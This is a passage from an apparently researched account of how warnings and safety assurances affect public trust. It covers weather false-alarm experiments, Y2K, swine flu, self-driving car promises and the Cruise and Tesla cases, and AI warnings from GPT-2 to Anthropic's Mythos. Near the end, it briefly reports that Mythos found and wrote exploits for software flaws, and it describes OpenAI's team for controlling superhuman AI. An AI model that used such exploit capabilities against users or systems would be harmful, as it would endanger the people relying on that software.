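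*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two remedies. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. It therefore paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised some groups to salt at that threshold and others at a lower or higher one. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability of freezing.

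*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation, describes the experiment and gives the figures for the 354 students in the analysis. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. A compliance score of 1 means students followed the advice no more closely than if they had not received it.

| Computer advises salting at | Times advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, advice and probability |
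|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Showing the probability made a significant difference to compliance, but raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not. At the 20% threshold, showing the probability also reduced the expected cost of students' decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920. Trust followed a different pattern from compliance, with students on average giving their highest trust ratings to the 40% threshold, at which the computer missed most of the freezes. They seem to have resented false alarms more than the missed freezes that replaced them.

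In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested the same idea in an experiment that didn't involve weather. In their first study, 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss or take the risk. Some saw the probability of loss, some a flat recommendation, some both and some neither. Recommendations worked better than probabilities at getting people to make the choice that was usually best, but probabilities worked better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Flat recommendations to depart from it sounded certain, so people lost faith when they proved wrong. Giving both captured most of the benefits, but in a second study, explaining how the recommendations worked was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities.

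A probability can also make people less careful. In LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, which had a slightly lower break-even point, salting was the right choice when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%. But students who saw that probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, apparently because the number looked small. Adding a recommendation helped. A forecaster warning of an unlikely disaster therefore has reason to give both the probability and a recommendation.

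### When precautions work

In June 2026 the authorities in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people to leave coastal homes because forecasters expected dangerous waves. One buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but damage on land was limited, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) points out that sound precautions can look like overreaction, whether they prevented the damage or the hazard was milder than forecast.

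When people act successfully on a warning, they remove the evidence that they needed to act, which is known as the prevention paradox. (Epidemiologists also use the phrase for a measure that helps a population greatly but offers each person little.) Suppose a danger is real and precautions have a 90% chance of preventing it. A quiet outcome is then 90% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was not, so in the Bayesian model it should hardly change anyone's mind. For the same reason, the people who gave the warning can't claim a quiet outcome as proof that they were right. Both sides need other evidence, such as what happened to people who took no precautions.

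### The year-2000 problem

For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail on January 1, 2000. Common estimates of the cost of checking and repairing the world's computers ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States.

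Few computer systems failed on the night of 31 December 1999. Those that did included the computers that processed data from some American spy satellites, which were down for several hours. Thousands of card terminals in British shops had already stopped working in the last days of December because they processed dates a few days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until months later.

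These failures, and the many that engineers found in tests before the date, prove that the fault was real. They do not show how much damage it would have done if left unrepaired. Sceptics point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late or spent much less and had few serious problems. Many small American businesses also did little to prepare and avoided serious trouble. On this evidence, waiting and fixing faults as they appeared would have achieved the same results as much of the advance spending, at lower cost.

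The comparison is partly unfair, however, because countries that spent little still received repaired software from the large international suppliers, and some depended less on computers. A bank with millions of linked accounts could not wait for a failure before making repairs, as a small shop could with its till. The most defensible conclusion is that the repairs prevented substantial disruption, that the more extreme predictions of collapse were wrong, and that nobody knows how much cheaper a sensible programme could have been.

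In February 2000, an American Senate committee put "Crisis Averted" in the title of its final report on the Y2K computer problem. People often use "Y2K" as shorthand for an expensive panic over nothing, but programmers who did the repairs tend to cite it as proof that warnings work. The quiet New Year was consistent with both views. Test logs were better evidence, but few members of the public ever saw them.

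### The 2009 swine flu pandemic

On June 11, 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new influenza virus, known as swine flu. Governments ordered huge quantities of vaccines and antiviral drugs. In July, British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths for planning purposes. Britain eventually counted 457 deaths. Newspapers had led with the worst case, though even the officials' low estimate of about 3,000 was too high.

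The WHO had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths worldwide by the time it declared the influenza pandemic over in August 2010. Most people who die of influenza are never tested, and researchers later estimated that the pandemic killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Even the higher estimate was far below the death toll that planners had feared.

The prevention paradox explains less here than for the year-2000 problem. In much of the northern hemisphere, the autumn wave peaked before most people could get the vaccine, so vaccination cannot be the main reason for the low toll. The virus was milder than the experts had feared. They had to decide in the spring, before anyone could measure how deadly it was.

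Critics accused the WHO of secrecy and conflicts of interest as well as a bad forecast. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money, unjustified fear and a lack of transparency. That month, journalists reported that some experts behind the WHO's earlier advice on stockpiling drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee secret, officially to protect the members from pressure. The secrecy made it hard to disprove the suspicion that they were serving drug companies.

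In 2011, an independent review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the membership of its emergency committee secret, for lacking a consistent way to describe how severe the pandemic was, and for responding poorly to fair criticism. The WHO defined a pandemic by how far a virus had spread, but the public took the word to mean that many people would die.

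Later changes in vaccination differed by country. In France, only about 8% of people got the pandemic vaccine. Among groups the state offered a free seasonal flu vaccine, uptake fell from 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to 52% the next winter, and stayed near or below that level for years. In surveys, the share of French adults unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. In the United States, where people had heard the same warning, seasonal vaccination rose slightly, from 41% to 43%.

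The French figures are the clearest sign of lasting damage, but they reflect a loss of trust in vaccination more than a loss of belief in the danger. Many people feared that companies had rushed the vaccine. The government had bought far more doses than it could use, and at first it relied on special vaccination centres instead of family doctors. In the summer of 2010, Finland and Sweden began investigating cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in people who had received one of the pandemic vaccines, and later research supported the link. Nobody can separate the effects of these problems from the effect of the predicted catastrophe not happening, but the American figures suggest that the lack of a catastrophe was not enough by itself to cause such damage.

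### Warnings about AI

In the weather studies, researchers can count hits and misses because a tornado warning covers a specific place and expires within the hour. A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe usually specifies no place and often no date, and it may be conditional on what companies and governments do. Researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm ratio for AI warnings without agreeing which statements count as warnings and when each one has failed.

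Some warnings about AI do contain dates. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and none arrived. The miss counts against his timetable, but not against his argument that such a machine would be hard to control. Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its language model GPT-2 as a false alarm, though the company had warned of possible misuse and had not predicted a disaster.

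Stating a probability helps less with AI than it did with road salt. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of frost on a hundred nights, listeners can check whether frost came on about ten of them. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade concerns an event that can happen only once and would leave no one to check the forecast. Suppose a listener thinks an expert who says 10% and one who says 1% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the listener should lower the first expert's chance of being right only to about 48% and raise the second's to about 52%.

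Giving a figure such as 10% is still more honest than flatly predicting doom, and the figure cannot become a false alarm just because nothing happens. But LeClerc's students neglected precautions even when odds of about one in five justified taking them. People may treat a one-in-ten chance of extinction the same way, particularly if the warning does not suggest anything they can do.

Other findings seem more likely to apply to AI warnings. Most people in the tornado studies did not know how often local warnings had been wrong, and those who trusted their weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. If people judge AI warnings similarly, a speaker's reputation will matter more than their actual record. The WHO's secrecy and the "unjustified" alarms in Trainor's survey suggest that suspicion about motives should also do more harm than an honest mistake. Developers are more exposed to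 that suspicion than weather forecasters because they sell the technology they warn about.

People may also tire of one speaker's warnings because of what others have said. In *Warning fatigue*, Mackie (2014) followed Australians through the 2011–12 bushfire season and concluded that media talk during the winter may have tired people before the official warnings began. Years of other people's headlines about killer robots could similarly tire readers before they see a careful technical warning about one AI model.

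Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, and most people are glad if the warning turns out to be wrong, but delaying an AI system could cost its developer billions of dollars and deprive its users of real benefits. That gives some developers and users a reason to call any uneventful year a false alarm. Eaves and colleagues describe a milder version of this in New Zealand, where one mayor refused to join other councils in declaring an emergency before a cyclone in April 2026 and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. They think distrust of institutions explains reactions like this better than tiredness with warnings does.

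They recommend that authorities publish a review after each emergency, as California requires, and involve the public in deciding what should trigger the next warning. AI developers could do something similar for narrow warnings, such as a warning that a model might help an amateur make a weapon. The company could state in advance which test results would change its mind, and later publish what the tests and any real misuse showed. This would build a record for warnings about particular models, but it would not settle whether the larger catastrophe is coming.

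## 2015 to 2026: self-driving cars and safety promises that could be counted

Unlike the missile-defence software that David Parnas criticised, self-driving cars could be shown to work in everyday use, although companies had to test them on public roads. Executives announced dates by which the cars would arrive, and American regulators required the companies to report crashes. Outsiders can therefore check both the promised dates and the safety assurances against what happened, which is rarely possible with other AI systems.

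### What companies promised, and by when

| Company and date | Promise or plan | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Selected families near Phoenix took rides, mostly with an employee at the wheel |
| Tesla, 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
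| Uber, 2016 | 75,000 self-driving cars in 2019 | A small test fleet |
| General Motors (Cruise), 2017 | A commercial robotaxi service in 2019 | No public service until 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars by 2022 for up to a million trips a day | A small service, mainly around Phoenix |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |
| Tesla, 2025 | Robotaxis for perhaps half the American population by the end of the year | Rides in Austin and the San Francisco area, with an employee in every car |

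Uber's figure comes from an internal plan that emerged in a lawsuit. The other companies made their forecasts in public.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, missed its target of a million rides a day by about as much as anyone missed theirs. In May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it was giving 10,000 rides a week, about one seven-hundredth of that rate. Yet Waymo now has by far the best published safety record in the industry, so missed deadlines would have been a poor way to predict which company would run safe cars.

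Delays did little to change people's long-term expectations. In a survey reported by Insurance Journal (2019), only 19% of respondents were comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car, but 55% believed most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. In 2026, after most of the deadlines in the table had passed, Gallup found that almost two-thirds of Americans still expected driverless vehicles to be common within ten years, the Miami Herald reported. Companies that gave up lost money, including Uber, which sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford, which closed its venture in 2022.

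### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her past movement. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

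Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms kept making the cars brake hard. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The employee at the wheel, whose job was to step in, had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor, who had welcomed Uber's cars after California objected to them, suspended the company's tests eight days after the crash.

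AAA, the American motoring association, began asking drivers in 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, three-quarters said yes (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 2017). Fear then eased, and *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust such a car than a year before. But the share who were afraid rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018 (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*).

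With about a thousand drivers in each survey, chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise. But the news also covered another crash, which killed a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system in California five days after Herzberg died. The rise also only returned fear to its level of a year earlier.

Drivers surveyed in the spring were reacting mostly to the deaths themselves, rather than to evidence of concealment. Days before Herzberg died, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit had emailed executives to complain that its cars were hitting things far too often, but the public learned of that email only in December 2018, months after the survey.

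### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, spent the summer of 2023 telling Americans that its cars drove more safely than people. It bought newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers" and said that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers.

On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

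Cruise's public statements described the braking but left out the dragging, and the company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise staff tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, left it out too. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

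California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

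Uber was testing on public roads again nine months after its car killed someone, whereas Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver after its car injured someone whom another driver had already hit. Concealment probably explains some of the difference, as it did in gene therapy. But Cruise was already offering a commercial service, and a car that drives off with a person underneath has a fault serious enough to justify a suspension on its own. General Motors also cited the cost and growing competition when it gave up.

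Regulators treated the affair as Cruise's failure, not the technology's. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California let it expand to Los Angeles. Drivers nationally hardly reacted. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that fear in AAA's surveys rose from 55% to 68%, but that rise, which nobody has a good explanation for, had happened by January 2023, nine months before the collision. In January 2024, with the scandal still fresh, the figure was 66%. Cruise's concealment ruined its standing with the officials it had misled, but it may have meant little to people who had never seen one of its cars.

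### Tesla's Autopilot in court

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. The name Autopilot suggests a more capable system, and in an AAA survey described in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like it to drive the car without any supervision. For those people, an exaggerated claim about what the car can do is also a false assurance of safety, because it leads them to look away from the road.

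In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

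The jury found that the system was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged McGee's overconfidence, but the jury did not rule separately on whether the advertising was false. The plaintiffs also told the jury that Tesla had failed to produce crash data that their own expert later recovered. Tesla denied hiding the data and blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator.

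In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to another Chinese report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

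Tesla has settled most similar cases before trial. One concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway. In an early ruling in 2025, the judge threw out the claim that Tesla had concealed defects but let the claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, calling the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla settled the case in September 2026 on undisclosed terms.

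The California DMV brought its own case in 2022, accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had complied, so no suspension took effect. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding of false advertising.

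Buyers who paid extra for self-driving software have had less success so far. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of Californians could not sue as a group over Tesla's statement, on its website since 2016, that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement, and did not decide whether it was true. The effect of a broken promise on public trust is hard to measure for the same reason, since it is difficult to show who saw the promise.

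The cases do not seem to have put drivers off Level 2 systems. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on yearly surveys of about 2,000 drivers. Trust in these systems rose over the period, and every concern the surveys covered declined.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers. It counts the miles its cars have driven with no one at the wheel and the crashes they were in, which it has to report to NHTSA. The count includes every crash above a given severity, whoever was at fault.

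It is harder to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes in the same cities and divide them by the miles people drove on ordinary streets there. They raise the number of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb.

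The newest figures run through June 2026 and cover 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports each result as a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, which together give the approximate totals.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
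| Any reported injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |

Luck matters more when the numbers are small. Waymo had three serious crashes against an expected 58, a reduction of about 95%. If the human figures are exactly right, the confidence interval, meaning the range of true reductions that fit the data reasonably well, is about 85% to 99%. For airbag crashes, which are more common, it is about 78% to 86%. Waymo's advantage is much too large to be luck, but the 95% figure could easily change.

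The advantage has also persisted as mileage has grown. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. By March 2026, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury.

### What critics say about the figures

Waymo has a stake in its own safety figures, but it lets anyone download the underlying data, and outsiders have run their own comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). This is a smaller reduction than Waymo reports for injuries, and it includes less serious crashes. The robotaxis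 did worse than people in Austin, but Waymo had barely started there by the end of 2024, so that result may rest on few crashes.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. The average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, whereas all of Waymo's cars are fairly new. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a 2024 study that compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had about 90% fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars, though sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a harder test.

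Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are rare. At the national average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance. The evidence on injuries is strong, but that number of expected deaths is still too small to tell whether Waymo's cars are half as likely as human drivers to kill someone or just as likely.

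Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. The AAA Foundation mentions robotaxis that passed stopped school buses and drove through active police scenes. A car that passes a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child is still unsafe, even though its crash record is perfect. The totals also combine many versions of the software, so they reflect past performance better than that of the latest version.

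These objections limit what Waymo can claim, but they do not overturn its main result, that its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates. That result does not support safety claims by Tesla or any other company, because their cars use different sensors and software.

### Did the figures restore trust?

Waymo's record improved while trust in self-driving technology was falling. The AAA Foundation found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers lost trust in the two highest levels of automation and became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in fully self-driving cars. The researchers suggest that news of crashes and risky behaviour by robotaxis may have affected drivers' views.

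They also followed 316 drivers who had answered at the start and end of the period. Of those who had first preferred full automation, 57% later chose less automation. This may not be disillusionment, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down, and nearly half of those who had wanted no automation moved up.

In the Gallup poll, the share of Americans who considered driverless vehicles the safest option also fell, from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2026. AAA's survey is slightly more encouraging. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars fell from 66% to 61% in the year to January 2025. The share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13% over the same period, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Fear was still higher than in 2022, before Waymo had driven most of its miles.

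Los Angeles is a better place to look for an effect because Waymo has driven 67 million miles there. University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. In 2026 more Americans were willing to consider using it, but their general impression of the brand got worse, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. Similarly, people in the experiment on fallible AI described earlier relied on the system again before they said they trusted it.

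People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among people who had already done so, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of them surely chose to ride because they were already comfortable, so the gap overstates how much a ride would reassure a nervous person.

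None of these surveys tested whether people had seen Waymo's figures, so they cannot show that good data fail to persuade. Most also asked about driverless cars in general. Someone who trusts Waymo but distrusts Tesla has no single answer to that question, and one company's record could reasonably change such answers only slightly.

People may also discount comparisons with the average driver. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, attributes this to the common illusion of being an above-average driver. A car that is safer than the average driver offers little to someone who believes they are too, although very few drivers can be twenty times safer than average.

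Much of the resistance to self-driving cars comes from objections that no safety record could answer, such as losing work or having no driver. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed a Pew survey of 4,631 adults and found that about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs (KPBS, 2026). According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 53% of 2,081 people polled in March 2026 were unwilling to use robotaxis, and trust stayed limited even when the pollsters asked them to imagine that the cars were completely safe.

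Texas has Waymo and Tesla robotaxis on its roads. In a poll described by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*, Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that run them.

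## 2019 to 2024: language models, early warnings and the charge that fear is marketing

Companies that built self-driving cars mostly tried to reassure people. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also warned the public about their own products. Since 2019, critics have called those warnings advertising.

### GPT-2

OpenAI was a little-known research laboratory when it trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening sentence in fluent English, though it did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that such models could be used to write misleading news, impersonate people online, and mass-produce abusive posts or spam. OpenAI withheld the full model and released one less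 than a tenth of its size. It called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Size of model released (parameters) | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Possible misuses, with no examples yet |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
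| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse |

Outside researchers tested the models between stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had picked some of the samples. By November, terrorism researchers had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

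By then, holding the model back served little purpose. Two graduate students at Brown University had posted a copy in August, and the software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger model in September. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study that draws on interviews with the people involved, Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. About four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a comparable model.

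### Was it a false alarm?

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people often recall that it did. The company also never said how much misuse, or by what date, would prove its concern justified, so whether the warning was right depends on how one interprets it.

If OpenAI meant that GPT-2 itself would do serious damage, it was wrong. Once OpenAI released the full model, anyone could download it, yet it never became a notable tool for fraud or propaganda. The lack of notable harm earlier in 2019 can't settle the question, because OpenAI was still withholding the full model then.

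If OpenAI meant that language models would make such misuse easy, it was right but early. Jack Clark, who led the company's policy team and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the episode in his newsletter in 2024. He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came much later, and with less effect than he had expected. The list omitted the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade text to make money. Clark thinks he and his colleagues had assumed wrongdoers were as skilled as they were, whereas misuse grew only when chatbots became simple enough for anyone to use.

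Some of OpenAI's staff also wanted to practise for later, more dangerous models. One senior member told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark described to him how propagandists might use it, but this did not fully convince him. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that the model would do little direct harm, but that laboratories needed a habit of caution before someone built something worse. This argument persuaded Leahy to keep his copy private.

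Practising on a weak model meant that people who heard only the warning could later count it as false. Many researchers suspected self-promotion from the start. Shevlane explains that a lab can hardly announce a new danger without also announcing a new ability, and university scientists already resented company labs for taking too much credit. One researcher joked that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

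Clark concluded that OpenAI should have run more experiments to support its list. He also suspects that holding the model back encouraged more people to copy it than publishing it would have.

Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company withholds a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes the writer Brian Phillips's complaint that the industry had always made "wildly overwrought claims". When Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available two months later, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the pattern "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement had later gone to Anthropic.

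The evidence was much stronger this time, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* explains. By Anthropic's count, Mythos wrote 181 working attacks in a test on the Firefox browser, compared with two for its predecessor. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in a security-focused operating system. A senior Linux developer outside the company had noticed that AI-written security reports, until recently laughably bad, had suddenly become good. The later sale does not show that the warning was false, because Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models more widely once it had safeguards.

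### The two statements of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. The letter had not predicted a disaster within six months, so the absence of one in that time could not refute it.

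Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered a new AI company two weeks before. This made it easy to dismiss the letter as an attempt to slow down a competitor, though that charge did not apply to the academics who signed.

The second statement, published on May 30, was the single sentence about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the head of Google DeepMind also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who had won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

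Critics raised the marketing charge the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled its columnist Brian Merchant's view that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The newspaper also noted that executives of the major AI companies had not signed the March letter. That letter asked them to give up six months of work, while the May statement committed them to nothing, so their signatures in May were weak evidence of how seriously they took the danger.

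Companies later made voluntary commitments, which they have kept unevenly. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

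### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise was less generous than it sounded. A company with 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise would owe the team 20 units, spread over four years. If the company's total grew to 500 units, those 20 units would be only 4% of it.

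By most accounts, OpenAI did not deliver even that. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, which then disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20%. OpenAI had published no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

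The broken promise to the Superalignment team bears directly on OpenAI's assurances because, unlike a late product, it concerned safety work itself. The resignations that followed also weaken the charge that OpenAI's warnings were only for show, since Leike and others in the company plainly wanted to do the work and left when they could not.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Wiener argued that the bill only required companies to do what they had already promised.

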